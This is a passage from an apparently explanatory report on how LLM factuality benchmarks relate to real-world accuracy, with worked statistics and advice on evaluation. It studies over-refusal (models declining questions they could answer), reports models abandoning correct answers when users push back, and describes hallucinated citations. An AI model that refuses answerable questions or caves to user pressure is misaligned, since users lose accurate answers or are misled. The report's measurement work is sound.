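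Some abstentions contain guesses. In one of the grader's worked examples, the question is who first proposed a thought experiment about fake barns. The response is that the model doesn't know, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. This counts as "not attempted" even though Ginet is the correct answer.

### Testing for over-refusal

A direct way to test whether a model declines appropriately is to ask the declined questions again and require an answer. If the model gets 5% of them right, declining was reasonable, but if it gets 70% right, declining withheld correct answers that users would have wanted.

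In their *Nature* experiment, Kalai's team ran models on SimpleQA with both the ordinary prompt and one that gave no credit for abstaining, which allows a rough version of this test. The estimates below assume that every extra correct answer in the second run came from a question the model had declined in the first, and that Claude Opus 4.5 answered nearly everything in the second run.

| Model | Declined at first | Right, when it chose to answer | Right, on declined questions |
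|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 63% | 43% | about 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 33% | 55% | about 27% |

Both models did much worse on the questions they had declined, so neither was declining at random. GPT-5-mini lost very little by declining, because it would have given about ten wrong answers for each extra right one. Claude Opus 4.5 lost more, about one right answer for every three wrong ones it avoided. With a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, declining was better on average for both models, but Claude Opus 4.5 would have done better to guess if the penalty were below about 0.37.

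An average of 27% can still hide some over-refusal, because a model may be able to answer a few of the questions it declines reliably, even if it cannot answer most of them. Testers could find those few by making the model answer each declined question ten times. If it gives the same correct answer nine times, it should not have declined.

Testers can also announce different penalties for wrong answers, as Kalai and colleagues propose, and see which answers the model stops giving. If it still declines when there is no penalty, the cause is habit or a filter. In the invented example, a penalty of 1 should remove the 60 answers with a 30% chance of being right and leave the other 40. If a model drops right and wrong answers in equal proportion, the penalty has made it answer less often without improving its accuracy on the questions it still answers.

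Moon's experiment with small models showed that the results depend on the prompt's wording as well as the penalty. A forced run therefore needs a prompt that gets the model to answer, and testers should report how many questions it still declined.

Gemini 4 Carbon would be an obvious model to test this way, because it declined or only partly answered somewhere between a third and just over half of the questions on AA-Omniscience v1.1. If it got more than half of those questions right when forced to answer, it would be declining too often under the benchmark's own penalty. Otherwise, its caution would be justified.

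## What a score says about everyday use

Wei and colleagues left open whether a model that does well on SimpleQA will also be accurate in longer answers. There is good reason to expect some connection, because a long answer consists of individual facts that a model without search has to recall. Background knowledge also helps a model search well. Size seems to help with both kinds of answer. *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024) tested 13 models on LongFact, a set of thousands of open-ended questions on 38 topics, and found that larger models were generally more accurate. SimpleQA's launch results showed the same pattern.

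Short-form tests differ from ordinary use because they choose questions for difficulty, switch search off and end the exchange after one reply. In a longer conversation, a model may repeat its own earlier mistake or give up a correct answer because the user objects, and a test that asks each question once can't detect this. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* (2026) describes a study backed by UNESCO and University College London in which every model tested abandoned accurate answers after users challenged them.

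### One model, four error rates

Results for OpenAI's GPT-5 show how much an error rate depends on the questions and on what counts as an error. All figures below are for the model without search.

| Test | What counts as an error | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| LongFact (two parts) | A false claim in a long answer | 1.1% and 1.4% |
| FActScore biographies | A false claim in a biography | 3.7% |
| SimpleQA Verified | A wrong answer, as a share of all questions | 44% |
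| HalluHard | Mostly, a claim that its cited source doesn't support | 65% |

The first two rows are OpenAI's own measurements of the reasoning version of GPT-5. LongFact covers well-documented subjects and lets the model choose which facts to mention, so it can stick to facts it recalls reliably. SimpleQA Verified questions cover less well-documented subjects, and each requires a specific fact.

Even an error rate of 1% per claim adds up over a long answer. If an answer contains 30 facts and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. At an error rate of 3.7%, it is about 68%. Real errors probably cluster, which would leave more answers free of them, but the error rate per claim would still be lower than the share of answers with an error.

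Rates this low are also hard to measure. LongFact's original checker, SAFE, uses a language model to split an answer into single facts and look each one up on Google. It agreed with paid human checkers on 72% of about 16,000 facts. In a sample of 100 disagreements, SAFE was right in 76. If it is also right whenever it agrees with people, it is wrong on about 7% of facts (24% of the remaining 28%). SAFE is therefore accurate enough to compare weak models, but a true error rate of 1% would be too small to distinguish from the checker's mistakes.

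### Long answers with sources

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test of long answers. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. One question is whether a court should admit testimony that a mechanic accused of assault had announced the night before that he was taking a trip to a city 1,000 miles away. The tested model answers three times, with another language model playing the user and writing the follow-up questions. The instructions require a source for every factual claim.

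To limit the cost, the team used 100 of the opening questions in each of the first three subjects and checked five randomly chosen claims from each reply. An automated judge looks for the cited source, reads its full text, and counts the claim as a hallucination if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. For programming questions, the judge instead counts the whole reply as a hallucination if the code installs, imports or calls something that doesn't exist.

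| Hallucination rate | Legal | Research | Medical | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| The same, with search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| The same, with search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.0% | 84.1% | 85.9% | 31.7% | 61.9% |

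No model averaged below 50% without search. Search lowered both averages considerably, but the rate rose slightly for GPT-5.2 on legal questions and for Claude Opus 4.5 on programming. Each figure is based on at most 1,500 claims or 600 replies, so differences of 2 or 3 points could easily be chance. The results show that search didn't help in those two cases, but they don't show that it did harm.

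With search, GPT-5 scores 95.1% on SimpleQA, but a large share of HalluHard's errors remain even when models can search. On HalluHard's research questions, search cut the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a bad reference from 28.1% to 6.4%, but the cited source still failed to support 51.6% of its claims, down from 73.8%. The model usually found a real paper but often attributed details to it that weren't there. For example, in a claim about SimpleQA itself, it cited the right paper but wrote that the questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge", when their answers must not change over time.

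These rates count a true statement with the wrong source as a hallucination, so they don't measure how often statements are false. It is also unusual to ask a model without search to cite sources from memory. The judge agreed with human annotators on 87.9% of its decisions about whether a source supported a claim, while the two annotators agreed with each other on 92.5%. The models date from early 2026 or before, so newer ones may do much better.

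The comparison with short-form scores is more durable than the absolute scores. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 76.4% of the questions on FACTS Parametric, Google's memory test, and Claude Opus 4.5 answered 30.6%. On HalluHard without search, Claude was two points ahead. Claude's habit of declining to answer explains some of the gap on FACTS Parametric, but not all of it, because Gemini was also far ahead on SimpleQA when the prompt asked both models for a best guess. FACTS Parametric and HalluHard agree better on models from the same company. GPT-5 beat GPT-5 mini on both tests, and so did Claude Opus 4.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5.

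Error rates rose with follow-up questions in subjects that required citations. Models see the whole conversation when they reply, and 3% to 20% of the bad references in first replies reappeared later. In programming, the rate fell as the conversation went on, probably because users moved from "build this" to "fix this function", which leaves less for the model to make up.

Fan and colleagues also wrote 350 short questions to test when models decline to answer. Some asked about real but obscure artworks and research papers, and others about invented ones. Models declined more often when the item was invented. Fan and colleagues suggest that a model has learned nothing about an invented painting, but just enough about an obscure one to guess. Models also declined far more often on these short questions than in long answers. A low hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience may therefore be a poor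 predictor of hallucination in long answers, because a model that declines to give a date when asked only for that might still include it in an essay.

### Do rankings agree across the FACTS Leaderboard?

Google's FACTS suite scores the same 15 models on four tests: recall from memory, search, questions about images, and "grounding", which requires a long answer to stick to a supplied document. If factual accuracy were a single ability, the four rankings would be similar. The table gives the rank correlations between tests, calculated from the published scores. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relationship.

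| Pair of tests | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Recall and images | 0.54 |
| Recall and grounding | 0.28 |
| Recall and search | 0.23 |
| Search and grounding | 0.04 |

Two unrelated rankings of just 15 models would have a correlation above 0.5 or below −0.5 about one time in twenty. Recall and search could therefore still be moderately linked, but the data rule out a close link. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked second on recall, first on grounding and thirteenth on search. OpenAI's o3 ranked fourth on both recall and search, and fourteenth on grounding.

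The suite's overall score is an average of the four tests, so models with similar overall scores can differ widely on individual tests. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash finished 0.1 points apart overall, but GPT-4.1 led by 21 points on recall and Gemini 2.5 Flash by 24 on grounding. Gemini was the better choice for a firm that wanted summaries of its contracts, and GPT-4.1 for one that wanted answers from memory.

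The image test also shows a trade-off between saying enough and saying too much, which one-line answers can't reveal. Cheng and colleagues had people list the essential facts for each question, and a response passes only if it covers them and contradicts nothing. One model was asked what a pictured Mexican locomotive was and when it was introduced. It identified the locomotive correctly but gave the wrong year, so it failed. Gemini 3 Pro covered the essential facts more often than GPT-5 (68.4% to 59.9%), while GPT-5 more often avoided contradictions (64.7% to 57.3%).

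### The same question on another day

Benchmark totals barely change from one run to the next, which can make individual answers seem steadier than they are. When Jackson and colleagues ran AA-Omniscience ten times, the net score had a standard deviation below half a point. A model could show that little variation across 6,000 questions even if it were equally likely to be right or wrong on as many as 900 of them, because the lucky and unlucky answers nearly cancel out in the total. Someone who asks one of those 900 questions would still have a 50% chance of getting a wrong answer.

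For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to several leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and graded each reply by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested civic topics such as voter ID and asylum support. The staff assessed consistency and openness about uncertainty as well as accuracy.

The findings are milder than the title suggests. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central misinformation on the sensitive topics. Chatbots were clearly inconsistent in "a handful of cases", including one where a model stopped giving a coherent answer. More often, they presented outdated information as current, or a rule from one UK nation as if it applied in all four. Full Fact used 22 hand-picked questions, so it can show that these faults occur but not how common they are.

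SimpleQA can't detect most of these faults because its rules exclude the questions that produce them. For example, the rules would exclude a question about housing benefit, because the answer depends on where a person lives and what the government decided last month.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) is a Google DeepMind benchmark that tests consistency. It has 544 prompts that most people find easy, arranged in groups of four close variants. In one, the model is given a picture of coffee mugs and must count those in front that have no steam rising from them. Under the strictest measure, a model gets credit for a group only if it is consistently right across repeated runs and across the variants.

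The top five models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts and succeeded at least once on every group, but they averaged only 85.8% on the strict measure. Among the 12 models that the paper compares most closely, the weakest succeeded at least once on nearly every group but was consistent on only 18.6%. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

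Much of the drop comes from requiring four correct attempts in a row. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, manages that only 89% of the time (0.97⁴). The exam was also filtered adversarially, since each group began with a prompt that at least one of five models got wrong in four tries, so models should do better on easy questions in general. And 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, which makes the exam weak evidence about facts in text. It still shows that a model can have an ability without using it every time, as *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* found for stored facts.

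### Tests on questions people ask

In the largest test of everyday answers, journalists from public broadcasters, including the BBC and America's NPR, graded how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news in 2025. Almost half of the answers had at least one significant problem and 20% had major factual errors, according to the German broadcaster DW.

Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025) reports significant problems in 76% of Gemini's replies, compared with 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity. A month earlier, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score on SimpleQA Verified. The two results are compatible because most of Gemini's faults were missing or wrong attributions, which a recall test doesn't measure. The Gemini app may also have been running a weaker model than the one Google's researchers tested.

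Wrong answers to consumer questions tend to leave out conditions. Which?, a British consumer organisation, found that ChatGPT's answer listed travel insurance as mandatory for visits to the Schengen area, when the law requires it only for travellers who need a visa. Copilot's answer was that a cancelled or delayed flight always entitles passengers to a full refund. The ODI, a data research institute, found that the quality of every model's answers to questions about British government services varied greatly. Giving the models sample answers to imitate, a common way to improve results, made their answers less accurate.

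For questions about new claims, how recent a chatbot's information is matters as much as how well it recalls facts. When Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about fake images and false stories then circulating online, several repeated misinformation, in some cases after Full Fact had published a correction. A chatbot with search also depends on which pages it can access. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, an audit of six chatbots, found that they relied heavily on English-language sources even for news in other languages. It also points out that chatbots from companies that respect the BBC's crawling restrictions will cite the BBC less, however good their search is.

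Developers have the best access to realistic questions because they hold the records of what users ask. OpenAI has an internal test made from anonymised ChatGPT prompts on which earlier models hallucinated, and its staff describe substantial improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5. Yet GPT-5.5 had a hallucination rate of 86% on AA-Omniscience. These results are compatible because a model can make fewer mistakes on common requests and still guess whenever it faces an obscure one.

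But OpenAI chose these prompts because earlier models had failed on them, so part of any improvement may come from chance failures that did not recur. The hallucination rates of 4.2% and 2% that OpenAI published for GPT-6 Astra are plausible for ordinary prompts, most of which a strong model answers correctly. A buyer would still need to know how closely OpenAI's prompts resemble the questions its own users will ask.

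### What a buyer can infer

A short-form score is most useful to a buyer whose product will answer from memory, for example because it must work offline or reply too quickly to search. It is also a reasonable guide for choosing between a large and a small model from the same company, since the larger one tends to do better on long answers too. A gap of 20 points is meaningful for that choice, but a gap of 3 is too small to matter much.

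A buyer can't use a benchmark score to predict how often a product will be wrong. GPT-5's error rates ranged from about 1% to 65%, and its SimpleQA score gave no indication of where in that range a particular use would fall. A product that searches or works from the company's own documents needs to be tested with the search tool and documents it will have in service. A product that holds long conversations needs to be tested on them, including with users who push back against correct answers.

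### Sampling one's own questions

The best questions for testing everyday use come from a record of what people have already asked. An evaluator should remove personal details and then draw questions at random, instead of collecting the mistakes that colleagues remember. A test built from remembered mistakes contains only questions the current model got wrong, so any replacement will look better, even one that is no more accurate.

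A random sample may contain too few of the questions where mistakes do the most harm. Suppose 80% of the questions to an advice service are simple and 20% depend on the person's circumstances. A random sample of 300 would include only about 60 of the harder kind. The evaluator can instead take 150 of each and weight the results by each kind's share of all questions. If the assistant is wrong on 4% of the simple questions and 20% of the harder ones, its overall error rate is 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 20% = 7.2%. Without the weights, the result would be 12%.

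Someone who knows the subject should write down the essential facts and conditions before seeing any model's reply, because omissions can be hard to notice in a fluent answer. For long replies, the evaluator can also check a fixed number of randomly chosen claims for errors, as Fan's team did. The list is still useful because a reply can avoid errors by leaving things out.

Three hundred questions are enough to find large problems. If the assistant gets 10% wrong, the margin of error is about 3.4 percentage points. If it makes no mistakes, its true error rate could still be about 1%. Repeating each question on several days shows whether the answers are stable, but it doesn't narrow those margins much, because they come mainly from which questions were sampled.

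Comparing two models takes fewer questions if both answer the same ones, because only the questions that one gets right and the other doesn't affect the comparison. Suppose model A alone is right on 24 questions and model B alone on 10. If the models were equally good, a split that uneven would occur only about 2% of the time, so A is very probably better for this use. The evaluator should keep the questions private and rerun them whenever the supplier changes the model.
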